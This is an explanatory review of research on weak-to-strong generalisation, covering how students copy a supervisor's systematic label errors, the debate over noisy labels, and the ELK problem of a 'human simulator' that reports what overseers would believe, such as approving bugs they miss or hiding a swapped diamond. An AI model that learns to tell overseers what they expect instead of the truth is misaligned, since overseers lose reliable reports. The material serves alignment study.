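The student improves on its supervisors when their errors are random, but does worse than they do when the errors are predictable. For the same reason, a teacher whose scores vary with their mood over the day could be a better source of essay scores than a steadier teacher with a small, consistent bias towards longer essays, even though choosing by accuracy alone would favour the steadier one.

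In simulations, Li and Cai found that the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the supervisor's errors were structured and 0.70 when they had no preferred direction. They constructed the supervisors themselves, so these figures don't show how common the problem is among real supervisors.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Li and Cai describe two possible worlds in which a developer can't identify the better supervisor by comparing the labels, or by training a student on each set of labels and comparing the results. Each problem has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use *u* and *z* but can't represent *v*. Supervisor A labels every problem 2u + z + v, and supervisor B labels it −2u + z − v. In one world the correct answer is u/2 + v, and in the other it is −u/2 − v.

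| | Truth is u/2 + v | Truth is −u/2 − v |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor A's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of a student trained on A's labels | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from training | −1 | +3 |
| Best weights for A and B | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

In the first world, training a student on A's labels makes the error larger, so the developer should use the labels as they are. In the second, the student greatly improves on A. The problems, both sets of labels, and every student the developer could train are identical in the two worlds, so without any correct answers, a method for deciding whether training on A's labels will help must be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

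Disagreement between supervisors doesn't reveal how large their shared error is. Suppose two teachers give an essay 70 and 74. If it deserves 72, one mark is two points too low and the other two points too high. If it deserves 60, the marks are 10 and 14 points too high. They differ by four points either way, because subtracting one mark from the other cancels out the correct score. Supervisors who make the same mistake may agree completely, as in the earlier example of the tests, but even those who often disagree can share a large error. That shared error also affects how much weight each supervisor should get.

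Correct labels for some of the problems would resolve the question, and the developer may not need many. The number needed to choose how to weight the supervisors grows with the number of independent ways in which their students differ, which is always smaller than the number of supervisors. It doesn't grow with the size of the student.

But any errors in these labels must be random, so an overseer who makes systematic mistakes can't supply them. A random sample can also miss a rare kind of problem. If that kind makes up 1% of problems, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none.

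Li and Cai's formulas assume squared loss and a linear learner, so a student trained on a blend of two sets of labels is the same blend of the students trained on each set separately. This holds when training adjusts only a final linear layer, even if it starts from zero and stops after a fixed number of steps. It generally fails when fine-tuning changes the whole network, or when the developer chooses new training settings for each set of labels. All their experiments were synthetic. The argument about disagreement is more general, because the correct score cancels out however the student learns.

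### Images with misleading backgrounds

A supervisor can also come to rely on a misleading feature because it has seen too few examples in which the feature misleads. Waterbirds, for instance, usually appear against water in photographs, so a classifier may come to rely on the background. The correlation between bird and background is spurious, and birds in unusual surroundings form the minority group. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, asked when a student can still outperform a weak supervisor trained on such data.

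In their theory, the answer depends on three minority shares: *l* in the supervisor's training data, *s* in the data that the supervisor labels for the student, and *t* in the test data. They assume that both models could represent the correct answer and that the student's representation is more compact. In the simplest case, the student represents the backgrounds quite differently from the supervisor and trains on unlimited labels. Up to a common factor, the errors are then

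supervisor: k + (t − l)²D

student: 1 + (s − l)²D

where *k*, which is at least 2, reflects how heavily the supervisor's representation mixes the background with the object, and *D* measures how different the two groups look to it.

If the two training sets have the same minority share, *s* equals *l* and the student always outperforms the supervisor, even when both sets are badly skewed. The supervisor's errors are smallest on the mix of backgrounds it trained on. In this case the student learns the supervisor's average error over the student's own training images, so the student does best when those images have the same mix as the supervisor's.

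When the minority group's share differs between the two training sets, the student can do worse than the supervisor even with unlimited labels. Suppose 40% of the supervisor's training images belong to the minority group, 10% of the student's do, and the test set is evenly split. The supervisor's error is k + 0.01D and the student's is 1 + 0.09D, so the student does worse if D exceeds 12.5(k − 1).

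Liu and colleagues tested the pattern on four image datasets, using five pretrained vision models and training only the final classification layer. The datasets contained correlations between birds and backgrounds, objects and backgrounds, age and gender, and cats or dogs and indoor or outdoor scenes. Minority examples made up between 0% and 5% of the original training sets.

When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, the student gained more accuracy as its own data became more balanced. When the supervisor had trained on the original skewed data, the student's average gain was positive on all four datasets if the student's data had the same skew, and it shrank as the student's data became more balanced. Collecting more varied problems for an overseer to label could therefore backfire if the overseer has little experience with the new ones.

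How far this applies to people depends on why they make mistakes. In the theory, all of the supervisor's errors come from noise in a limited training set, and with enough labels it would become perfect. Such a supervisor resembles a reviewer who has seen too few programs of some kind, but not one who firmly believes that passing tests is enough, because seeing more programs won't by itself correct that belief.

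Liu and colleagues also tried to fix the mismatch. After the usual training, they retrained the student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that penalises disagreement with the label less. If the student gives the label a probability of 0.01, the usual loss is 4.6, while one version of the gentler loss is about 1.4.

Retraining raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative improvements of 4% to 12% across the four datasets. When the supervisor's data were skewed and the student's were balanced, selecting by confidence removed a larger share of the minority examples, which made the student's data more like the supervisor's. Accuracy on the worst-performing group still rose on average, by 4% to 21% in relative terms, on the three datasets where that group was clearly defined.

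### Limited data and early stopping

Whether a student repeats its supervisor's mistakes can also depend on how much data the student has and how long it trains. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, studied this with noisy artificial images that contain easy clues, hard clues or both. In their simulations, 40% of the images had only easy clues, 30% only hard clues and 30% both. The weak supervisor, a linear model, scored 85.1%. It can use the easy clues but can do no better than guess on images with only hard ones. The student was a small nonlinear network that could in principle classify every image correctly.

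The student can learn the hard clues from images that contain both kinds, because the supervisor labels these images correctly using the easy clue and the student learns to associate the hard clue with the correct label too. With human overseers, this would require problems that they can judge by simple means but that also contain the features that matter in harder cases.

The results depended on the number of labelled images:

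- With 75 images, the student fitted every label but scored about the same as its supervisor on new images.
- With 2,000, it again fitted every label, including the wrong ones, but outperformed its supervisor. It had memorised the wrong labels without letting them affect most new images.
- With 20,000, it became almost perfect on new images early in training, while still disagreeing with the wrong labels in its training set. Further training then lowered its accuracy on new images.

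Oh and colleagues prove that, when data is abundant, the student at some early point in training gives the true answer for every training image, including the mislabelled ones. They observed the later decline but did not prove that it must happen.

Their explanation is that the relative influence of right and wrong labels shifts during training. With this kind of yes/no loss, an example pulls on the student's output with a strength of one minus the probability the student assigns to that example's label. Once the student assigns 99% to the correct answers, a right label pulls with a strength of 0.01 and a wrong one with a strength of 0.99. One wrong label then pulls as hard as 99 right ones, and the student can start to unlearn correct answers it had learned.

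A test with altered images of handwritten digits gave weaker support. The student had to tell odd digits from even ones, and the researchers made some digits very faint to serve as the hard clues. Averaged over five runs, the student scored 1.4 points below its supervisor with 500 training images, 2.4 points above it with 1,000 and 0.7 points above it with 2,500. This matches the predicted rise and fall, but the student's scores had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4.0 points across runs, so the pattern could partly be chance.

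Early stopping would also be hard to use near the limit of what people can check. In the simulation with 20,000 images, the student's agreement with its training labels kept rising while its accuracy on new images fell, so a developer who had only those labels wouldn't see the decline.

Stopping training early also works only if the student learns the truth before it learns the mistakes. In these simulations, the supervisor's labels on the hardest images were right about half the time, so the student had no consistent wrong answer to learn. A systematic error can be much easier to learn than the truth. For example, "approve whatever passes its tests" is a simpler rule than "approve whatever works", and a student that learned it first would still follow it if training stopped early.

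## Experiments that change which labels are wrong while keeping the error rate fixed

If the theory is right, two sets of labels with the same number of mistakes can produce very different students. Burns and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their 2023 weak-to-strong paper, with three experiments that varied how easily a student could reproduce its supervisor's mistakes.

### Mistakes the student can reproduce exactly

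The first experiment used SciQ, a set of science questions, each with a proposed answer to mark as correct or incorrect. Burns and colleagues ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded its internal state for each one as a long list of numbers. The student was a linear probe that used the whole list, and the supervisor was a linear probe that used only the first part. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly by giving no weight to the rest of the list.

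They trained the supervisor on 10,000 questions, had it label another 13,000, and trained the student on those labels. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor, even though it had access to more of the information in the model. On test questions, it agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it was repeating the supervisor's mistakes. It didn't repeat all of them, probably because it had limited training data and a mild penalty on large weights.

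Burns and colleagues then made new labels by randomly flipping correct ones until the error rate equaled the supervisor's. When they trained the same student on these labels, it was much more accurate than the labels were.

The third version is the most informative. It randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor that read 300 numbers, so the student's training data contained both random and systematic mistakes. The student removed the random mistakes but kept the systematic ones, so it was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flipping.

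This makes PGR harder to interpret. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a supervisor is right 75% of the time, that random flips bring its labels down to 65%, and that a student trained on correct labels would score 90%. A student that removes the random flips and nothing else scores 75%, which gives a seemingly good PGR of 0.4, even though the student has corrected none of the supervisor's own mistakes. A positive PGR alone therefore doesn't show whether a student corrected any of those mistakes or only averaged out the noise.

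The experiment used one dataset and a student designed so that it could copy its supervisor. It shows what happens when copying is easy, but not how easy copying is for a language model fine-tuned on someone else's labels.

### Six sets of labels with the same accuracy

The second experiment used fine-tuned language models and several datasets of yes/no questions. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues made six sets of labels, all with the same error rate as a particular weak model. The sets differed only in which labels were wrong.

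| Scheme | Questions with wrong labels | An overseer who would make these mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | those the weak model gets wrong | the stand-in used in the main experiments |
| Random | chosen by chance | a tired reviewer |
| Longest prompt | the longest | someone who misjudges every long question |
| Shortest prompt | the shortest | someone who misjudges every short question |
| Strong model unsure | those where a strong model trained on correct labels is least confident | someone who fails where the student also struggles |
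| Strong model confidently right | those where that strong model is most confident and right | someone who fails where the student finds the answer obvious |

The students' results varied widely between schemes. Burns and colleagues plotted the results for each dataset but didn't average them for each scheme, so the size of the effect is hard to quantify. They described how training progressed under three of the schemes. Students trained on the weak model's labels often improved at first and then started to learn the weak model's mistakes. Students trained on the longest-prompt labels learned the mistakes in those labels much faster, while students trained on labels with random mistakes often kept improving throughout.

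The theory predicts that order. Random mistakes have no pattern to learn, but if the wrong labels are all on the longest questions, a student can fit every label by learning the length above which labels are wrong.

The longest-prompt scheme is harsher than most human error because it mislabels every long question. Someone who couldn't judge long questions at all would still get about half of them right by guessing. To reproduce the scheme's labels, a student has to work out the right answer and then reverse it if the question is long, whereas a human rule such as "approve whatever passes its tests" is simpler than judging correctly. The scheme could therefore overstate or understate the danger from human mistakes.

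The last scheme may be the most relevant to supervising very capable models. Problems near the limit of what people can check can be ordinary for the model, in which case some of the overseer's wrong labels will fall on questions the model would otherwise answer confidently and correctly. A developer couldn't construct this scheme in practice, because choosing the questions requires a strong model that has already learned from correct labels.

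### Putting the supervisor's answer in the question

Burns and colleagues suspected that imitating a weak model was unusually hard for their students, and that imitating people would be easy for future models. In their third experiment, they removed this difficulty by adding "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect" to every question, depending on the weak model's answer, and then asking the student what it thought. The student could match every label by copying it from the prompt.

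The average PGR fell to 0.002 ± 0.003, from about 0.2 on the original tasks, so the students did no better on average than their supervisor. A modified loss that reinforces a student's own confident answers had given a PGR of about 0.8 on the original tasks, but here it gave 0.046 ± 0.108. It still helped on several tasks, though its average PGR can't be distinguished from zero.

The students hadn't lost any knowledge, since the questions were otherwise the same, but they had an easier way to reduce the loss than working out the answer. The setup is extreme, because a real overseer doesn't write their verdict into the problem. To copy a person's labels, a student would have to predict the verdict from the problem itself, which could be easier or harder than solving it, depending on the person. The result describes the limiting case, where predicting the overseer is trivial and plain fine-tuning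 on the overseer's labels recovers almost nothing.

### Signs of copying in the main experiments

Burns and colleagues added no artificial mistakes to the labels in their main experiments, so copying of mistakes in these experiments is better evidence about ordinary training. They looked at how accuracy changed during training and how often students agreed with their supervisors.

When the student was only a little stronger than its supervisor, accuracy on new questions usually rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose and then fell, well before the student had gone through the training data once. Since the student had not yet seen any example twice, it must have been learning something general about which labels the supervisor gives, including its mistakes, rather than memorising repeated examples, as models usually do when they overfit.

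To measure the damage, Burns and colleagues picked the best moment to stop, using correct labels that a real developer wouldn't have.

| Task | Gain in PGR from stopping at the best moment |
|---|---|
| Language tasks, compared with training to the end | 15 points |
| Language tasks, compared with stopping when the fit to the weak labels was best | 10 points |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer | about 5 points |

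These gains are probably slightly too high. As Burns and colleagues acknowledge, picking the best of many noisy accuracy measurements favours the lucky ones. A comparison of the first two rows shows that a developer with only the weak labels could have got about a third of the 15 points. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes, from theory and from experiments with language models, that the student shouldn't train so long that it overfits the weak labels.

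The second sign was that students consistently agreed with their supervisors at a high rate, often noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. On yes/no questions, a student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. If the student made mistakes unrelated to the supervisor's, they would agree less often. Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy therefore means that the two tend to be wrong on the same questions.

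For example, suppose a supervisor is right on 60% of questions, the student is right on 75%, and they agree on 75%. Both are then wrong on 20% of all questions, so the student repeats half of the supervisor's mistakes. If the student's mistakes were unrelated to the supervisor's, it would repeat only a quarter of the supervisor's mistakes.

A student can make the same mistakes as its supervisor without copying them, though. Two models with similar pretraining may give the same wrong answers to hard questions, even if both train on correct labels. To separate the two explanations, one would have to train the same strong model on ground truth and compare how many of the supervisor's mistakes it and the student each repeat.

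### Larger students repeated fewer mistakes

When Burns and colleagues trained student models of different sizes on the same supervisor's labels, the larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels and their training wasn't stopped early. Burns and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to fit a pretrained model to a smaller model's mistakes with fairly little data. They also cite earlier work on distillation, in which one model is trained to reproduce another's outputs. That work found this surprisingly difficult even for models with plenty of capacity.

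The finding is encouraging, but part of it is unsurprising. On a yes/no question that the supervisor gets wrong, a student either repeats the mistake or gives the right answer. So when larger students repeat fewer mistakes, they are simply right more often on those questions, as one would expect of larger models.

It is also consistent with the rise and fall in accuracy, because a large student may repeat fewer mistakes than a small one at the end of training but more than the large student itself did halfway through.

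PGR rose with student size on the language tasks but fell on chess puzzles, where accuracy flattened out as the students grew. On the ChatGPT preference data, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The trend in copied mistakes was measured in 2023, with GPT-4 as the largest student and labels made by small models. The appendix suggests that this trend could reverse if the mistakes were easier to predict.

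Burns and colleagues also added random noise to the weak model's labels to make them harder to imitate. The students reproduced the labels less closely, especially early in training, but ended up no more accurate. That fits the SciQ result, since random noise doesn't remove the systematic mistakes in the labels.

### Addition with random and self-made mistakes

Later work has more often adopted the idea that error structure matters than repeated these experiments. Li and Cai, for instance, cite a 2025 finding by Goel and colleagues that the gain in weak-to-strong training depends on how well the supervisor and student complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. The closest test of random against systematic mistakes uses a different setup, in which a model labels its own training data.

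Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained a model with 14 million parameters to add numbers written with the last digit first. It first trained on correct answers to short sums. In each later round, it answered slightly longer sums and trained on its own answers along with the earlier data. A model that had been given correct answers for sums of up to 16 digits, and none after that, eventually handled sums of 100 digits almost perfectly.

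To test how much error the process could tolerate, they took a model that had started with sums of 1 to 10 digits and progressed to 18. They then trained it on 19-digit sums, with some answers replaced by random numbers of the same length. The model stayed accurate on 19- and 20-digit sums even when 80% of the 19-digit answers were random. It did worse when trained on answers from an earlier version of itself than on randomly corrupted answers of similar accuracy, with the same amount of data and length of training.

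This is close to the case the clean difficulty split leaves out, because the model had correct labels for easy problems and faulty ones for hard problems. It also explains how a model can still learn at an error rate that would ruin training on yes/no questions. Two random 19-digit answers almost never match, so the wrong answers don't follow any common rule. The 20% that are right all follow the rules of addition, which the model has already learned from shorter sums.

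In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues varied the kind of mistake more finely. They first found that the model's own wrong digits were mostly off by one and that it tended to drop digits near the end of the answer. They then added four kinds of artificial mistake to its training data: random answers, answers with the last three digits shifted by one, answers with up to three digits missing near the end, and answers with both faults. After five more rounds, the mistakes that resembled the model's own had done more damage than random answers. The model tolerated every kind better if it had already completed 20 rounds instead of 5.

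More data didn't average out the model's own mistakes either. Lee and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds on sums of up to 10 digits and had each one produce between 10,000 and 1,000,000 answers to 11-digit sums. When training on these answers, they repeated the smaller sets more often to keep the total number of 11-digit examples the same. If the mistakes were random, a larger variety of examples should help. But for models that got less than 98% of the 11-digit sums right at the start, larger sets reduced accuracy on both 11 and 12 digits. There was no clear pattern for models that started above 98%.

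Over further rounds, the model also got worse at the 19-digit sums whose wrong answers were in its training data, so it was memorising those mistakes. In many cases it still learned to add longer numbers, as though the bad examples were exceptions. Oh and colleagues saw the same thing in their simulations, where a student could fit every wrong label with little loss of performance on new images.

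How much the labeller's mistakes have in common depends on the task. Lee and colleagues also trained five models on multiplication, again with different random seeds. On products of five- and six-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average. When at least four of the five agreed on an answer, it was right 93.3% of the time. The models' mistakes must have varied a good deal between seeds, or voting wouldn't have helped so much.

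These results come from very small models and problems with exact answers. The labeller was also an earlier version of the student, which probably makes the results worse than usual, because a model can easily learn mistakes that a near-copy of itself has already made.

*ErrOPD* (2026) suggests that it also matters whether the student already makes the mistake occasionally. It studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and a teacher model's probabilities serve as the training signal. Under the standard form of this training, the student gets little correction on choices it almost never makes. A student that initially made the teacher's error in at least 0.11% of its answers, or about one in 900, came to make it at least half as often as the teacher within 42 training steps. A student that initially made it in 0.05% of answers or fewer didn't. In another model,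 the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%.

A student could still learn rare mistakes along with a useful correction. One student often continued lists past their proper end. Its teacher didn't do this, but sometimes stopped lists too early. Training corrected the student's original error but also taught it to stop early. A teacher without that fault corrected the original error just as completely and passed on no mistake. Fine-tuning on labels is different because the student has to fit every label, even one it would never have given as an answer.

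### The dispute over what noisy labels show

Researchers disagree about what these results mean for AI safety. Much of the argument took place in the comments under *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Zack M. Davis's 2024 fictional dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Doomimir argues that people who rate an AI's behaviour will make mistakes, so training will favour an AI that models the rating process over one that behaves as its developers intended. Simplicia doubts this because neural networks can learn from data in which most of the labels are wrong.

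Her evidence comes from *Deep Learning Is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, by Rolnick and colleagues (2017), who trained networks to recognise images, including handwritten digits. Networks did well on the digits even with 20 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. With ten possible digits, an average of two of the 20 random labels are right. Out of 21 labels, then, an average of three are right and each of the nine wrong digits appears twice. About 86% of the labels are wrong, but the right one is still the most common, which helps explain why the networks could learn.

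The dialogue ends before Doomimir replies. In the comments, people discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that a system learning from their feedback will learn those errors too. Two alignment researchers disagreed about what the experiments show, with John Wentworth arguing that they support Yudkowsky's claim and Alex Turner that they count against it.

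Rolnick and colleagues also ran a version in which the wrong labels were biased towards a digit that is easy to confuse with the right one. Wentworth pointed out that the right label was still always at least as common as the wrong one. By his reading of the plots, accuracy fell from almost 90% to about 50% when the two became equally common. He expected it to fall towards zero if the wrong label became more common than the right one.

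Turner replied that mislabelling something often, but not most of the time, is also a predictable, easily described error. He argued that if networks learned such errors, accuracy should get meaningfully worse as the errors became more frequent, and it didn't. Wentworth answered that the network probably does learn the error. If a fifth of the ones are labelled as sevens, it will give "seven" a probability of about 20%, but researchers score only its most probable answer, which is still "one".

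The mathematics of label frequencies supports Wentworth on this point. It also implies that the result depends on how the model is scored. Language models often sample their answers from their predicted probabilities. A model that did this would label about a fifth of the ones as sevens, even though it would get a perfect score if only its most probable answer were counted.

Turner reasonably objected that accuracy in the plots fell well before the wrong label became as common as the right one. On Wentworth's account, it should have stayed level until then. Another commenter plausibly suggested that the networks had too little data to average out the noise. With 210 labels for a given digit, mixed in the proportions above, the expected counts are 30 right labels and 20 of each wrong one. But there are nine wrong digits, and about a third of the time at least one of them will match or outnumber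 the right digit by chance. With 2,100 labels this would almost never happen.

The digit experiments neither refute nor confirm Yudkowsky's claim, because they never include the case that worries him, where raters get a certain kind of question wrong more often than right. They do refute the broader claim that any predictable error in the labels will make the student's answers wrong. The longest-prompt labels that Burns and colleagues used do include the missing case, and students learned those mistakes quickly.

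Both men also cited the main experiments by Burns and colleagues. Turner stressed that stronger students kept improving on the labels of the same weak teacher and repeated fewer of its mistakes. He concluded that the problem isn't obviously lethal, though he accepted that labelling mistakes would make some things go wrong. His description fits the language tasks but not chess, where larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap.

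Wentworth used the plots to estimate how much the supervisor's mistakes lowered the student's accuracy. He considered a supervisor that is right on about 60% of language questions and a mid-sized student that agrees with about 90% of the supervisor's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. Of all the questions, the student alone was wrong on 6%, and both were wrong on 28%. He attributed all 28 points to copying and concluded that copying was already the main obstacle to better performance.

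Another commenter objected that the student might have got many of those questions wrong anyway. We can check this using PGR. Wentworth's student is right 66% of the time, six points more than its supervisor. If training on correct labels would have eliminated all 28 points of error, the same model would score 94%, and the PGR would be 6/34, or about 0.18. Burns and colleagues report PGRs above 0.2 on language tasks even for very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students.

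| PGR of Wentworth's student | Score with correct labels | Errors due to the weak labels | Errors that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 94% | 28 points | 6 points |
| 0.2 | 90% | 24 points | 10 points |
| 0.5 | 72% | 6 points | 28 points |

Wentworth's conclusion therefore holds if the student recovers about a fifth of the gap, and fails if it recovers half. He estimated his inputs roughly from plots that combine many tasks, so we can't tell from them which row is closest for a given student. Even in the first two rows, some of the loss could come from random label errors, which slow learning without teaching any particular mistake.

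The commenter who raised the objection still thought the appendix on error structure was the best reason to doubt the optimistic reading, because students in those experiments overfitted heavily when the mistakes were easy to predict. Another participant expected that developers could usually keep stronger students from getting worse by stopping training at the right time, but that performance would level off because they would have to stop earlier and earlier. He said even this depends on how quickly models learn the task, how quickly they learn the labeller's mistakes, and how both speeds change as models grow. Burns and colleagues compared the two speeds for mistakes made by small models and by simple rules, and found that which was faster depended on the kind of mistake.

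## Learning to predict human judgement instead of the truth

The mistakes in those experiments came from small models, simple rules and chance. Human mistakes could be easier for a language model to learn, because it has already read many of them. A student trained on a person's labels might therefore learn to predict what that person would say, even on problems it could have answered correctly.

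Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out this worry in detail in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that runs a building full of sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to a human viewer. But some sequences would remove the diamond and put a convincing fake in front of the camera. To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor must represent the theft in some way, even though the viewer would see only what looks like the diamond.

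Christiano and colleagues want to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter is the student here. The obvious approach is the clean difficulty split again, with the reporter trained on simple cases that people are sure about in the hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

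### Two reporters that fit the same labels

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents about the world into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the list of actions, and answers with that. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake that no viewer could spot, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

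A model that reports the truth and a simulator that predicts human judgement give the same answer in every case that people judge correctly, so they have the same loss. Correct labels on easy problems therefore can't rule out the simulator. Labels on hard problems can favour it, because only the simulator fits the label when the overseer is wrong.

Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 programs, ten of which have a bug the overseer would always miss. The translator rejects those ten and the simulator approves them. The table shows how often each would contradict the overseer's labels.

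| What the overseer does | Labels the translator contradicts | Labels the simulator contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels 990 correctly and leaves the ten blank | 0 | 0 |
| Labels 700 correctly and leaves 300 blank, including the ten | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the ten blank and makes ten random slips elsewhere | 10 | 10 |
| Labels 990 correctly and confidently approves the ten | 10 | 0 |

Ten confident mistakes give the simulator an advantage, but 300 blank labels don't, and neither do ten random slips, which nobody can predict. If both reporters assign 99% probability to their own answers, the translator's total loss in the last row is about 56 and the simulator's is about 10. The ten wrong labels are 1% of all labels but account for 82% of the translator's loss.

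A student can learn the overseer's mistake from only ten wrong labels in 1,000 if it can tell which bugs will fool the overseer. It can then treat those ten programs as a separate kind, and every label of that kind is wrong. This fits the earlier result that a student learns a mistake only if the overseer makes it more than half the time on problems the student treats as alike.

Training may not find the simulator even if it fits the labels better, because training may favour one reporter for other reasons, such as simplicity. Each of the ten wrong labels adds about 4.6 more to the translator's loss than to the simulator's, or 6.6 bits. If the simulator took 1,000 more bits to specify, and training weighed complexity and fit equally, about 150 such labels would cancel the translator's advantage in simplicity. Real training isn't this tidy, but the calculation shows that the number of wrong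 labels can matter more than their share. Those 150 labels would be 15% of a dataset of 1,000 but only 0.015% of a dataset of a million, so collecting more labels of the same quality could lead training to favour the simulator.

Christiano and colleagues similarly think that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, developers could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. At that rate, the training set would probably contain no mistakes.

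Even so, they don't regard wrong labels as the hardest part of the problem. They mention that Yudkowsky expected such labels to cause trouble for sufficiently powerful systems, though he seemed tentatively optimistic about current ones. They worry more about the tie, since training could produce a simulator even from perfect labels. If researchers found a method that favoured the translator when the two tied, it would still work despite a few mistakes. Developers could then reduce the mistakes by training another model to point out how a judgement might be wrong. The overseer might leave many questions blank, which is acceptable as long as enough confident and correct judgements remain.

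### Better labellers and other ways to break the tie

Developers could also try to get labels from someone who knows more than the usual overseer. In the diamond example, one person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the footage truthfully. Christiano and colleagues suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses a person could think of. The person tampering exploits number 9, while a viewer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates this viewer contradicts the label.

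A reporter that simulates a more thorough viewer, one who checks all 100 weaknesses, would still fit the training data. It would fail only when the AI system found a weakness that no person could think of, and training data labelled by people can't include such a case. AI assistants would help the labellers understand more cases, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a similar problem could reappear beyond the new limit of their understanding.

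Another approach is to look for telltale patterns in a simulator's answers. Suppose a harmless-looking action often leads to footage of a safe diamond, and the predictor has learned that this happens because the action helps with tampering. The predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to the system really saving the diamond. A person doesn't know what the action does and considers the two explanations equally likely. A simulator of this person will therefore report tampering 25% of the time and a real rescue 25% of the time, but almost never both. If the two events were independent, they would coincide about 6% of the time.

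A developer could penalise this pattern without knowing any correct answers. However, a reporter might learn to hide it by adjusting a simulator's answers until the pattern disappeared, and Christiano and colleagues think this could take less computation than honest translation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could earn that reward by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the explanations a person would find possible.

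These arguments are about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, so their failed attempts don't show how often ordinary training produces a simulator.

### Which is simpler to learn

An optimist could reply that the truth is simpler than human judgement. Predicting an overseer who is usually right seems to require working out the right answer and then deciding whether the overseer would miss it. The simulator would then be a translator with an extra step, and training would tend to find the translator first. Burns and colleagues cite a supporting hypothesis from Wentworth, who suggested in 2020 that neural networks tend to develop "natural abstractions", concepts that should be easier to draw out of a model.

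But a person's judgement doesn't have to pass through the truth, as with the reviewer who approves whatever passes its tests.

Christiano and colleagues give a more precise example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three fixed rules. In their example, the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid and explain what they see in terms of objects that move, flicker or collide. To report whether an object is present, the translator needs the object's exact pattern of cells, so the translator's description grows in proportion to the object's size. The simulator needs only the rough rules people use for how objects behave, and the length of those rules grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator can be both simpler and faster than the translator.

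The example proves that the truth isn't always simpler, but the gap between cells and objects in it is much wider than the one between a language model's knowledge and an ordinary question about whether a program works. Language models learn from text in which people discuss bugs directly, so they may already represent "this program has a bug" in something close to human terms.

Training on human writing also makes people easier for a model to predict. The model has to predict false statements as well as true ones, and it does this better if it can tell from the context who is writing and what they believe. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency. They suspect that people will be easier to imitate than the small models in their experiments, because they expect future models to have prominent internal representations of human behaviour, while their student models may have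 had nothing comparable for a small model's behaviour.

If so, comparing the full complexity of the two reporters is misleading, because training only has to add what the pretrained model lacks. Christiano and colleagues discuss reporters that could reuse the predictor's own model of people, but they focus on reporters that simulate people from scratch because they think those will be harder to prevent.

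The evidence on imitation saliency is indirect. Putting the weak label in the prompt showed what happens when copying is trivial, but it didn't measure how easily a model can predict a person. Larger students copied fewer of the small models' mistakes, but they could still be better than smaller students at predicting people.

### Whether a little training brings out the truth first

Burns and colleagues offer a second reply, which allows that a pretrained model can represent both the truth and what people would say. They suggest that the labels only need to draw out what a capable model already knows, not teach it the task. A small amount of fine-tuning might be enough to do this before the model learns the details of its labellers. They agree that a model trained on unlimited data should end up imitating its labellers perfectly, so the approach depends on keeping training short.

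Their paper's strongest evidence for this reply comes from prompting. On seven language tasks, they gave models five labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning them. With correct labels, the largest models did about as well on many of these tasks as they did after fine-tuning. With labels from a weak supervisor, the largest models still matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels. Five examples can convey the task, but they can hardly convey the supervisor's mistakes in detail.

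Accuracy was lower with five weak labels than with five correct ones, so even a few labels can mislead a model. The rise and fall in accuracy during fine-tuning also fits the second reply. But in both cases the supervisor was a small model. If human judgement is already prominent in the student, five examples might get it to answer as the person would just as quickly as they would get it to answer correctly.

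### Models that give wrong answers on cue

Researchers can study part of this question by looking inside a model that has learned to give wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a particular kind of mistake when the name Bob appeared. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models.

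Bob's mistakes follow rules that a person might conceivably use:

- When judging whether a city is the capital of its region, Bob goes by whether it is the region's largest city.
- When judging whether a review is positive, he looks for words from a list of 2,000 positive ones.
- When judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he looks for words such as "not" and "never".
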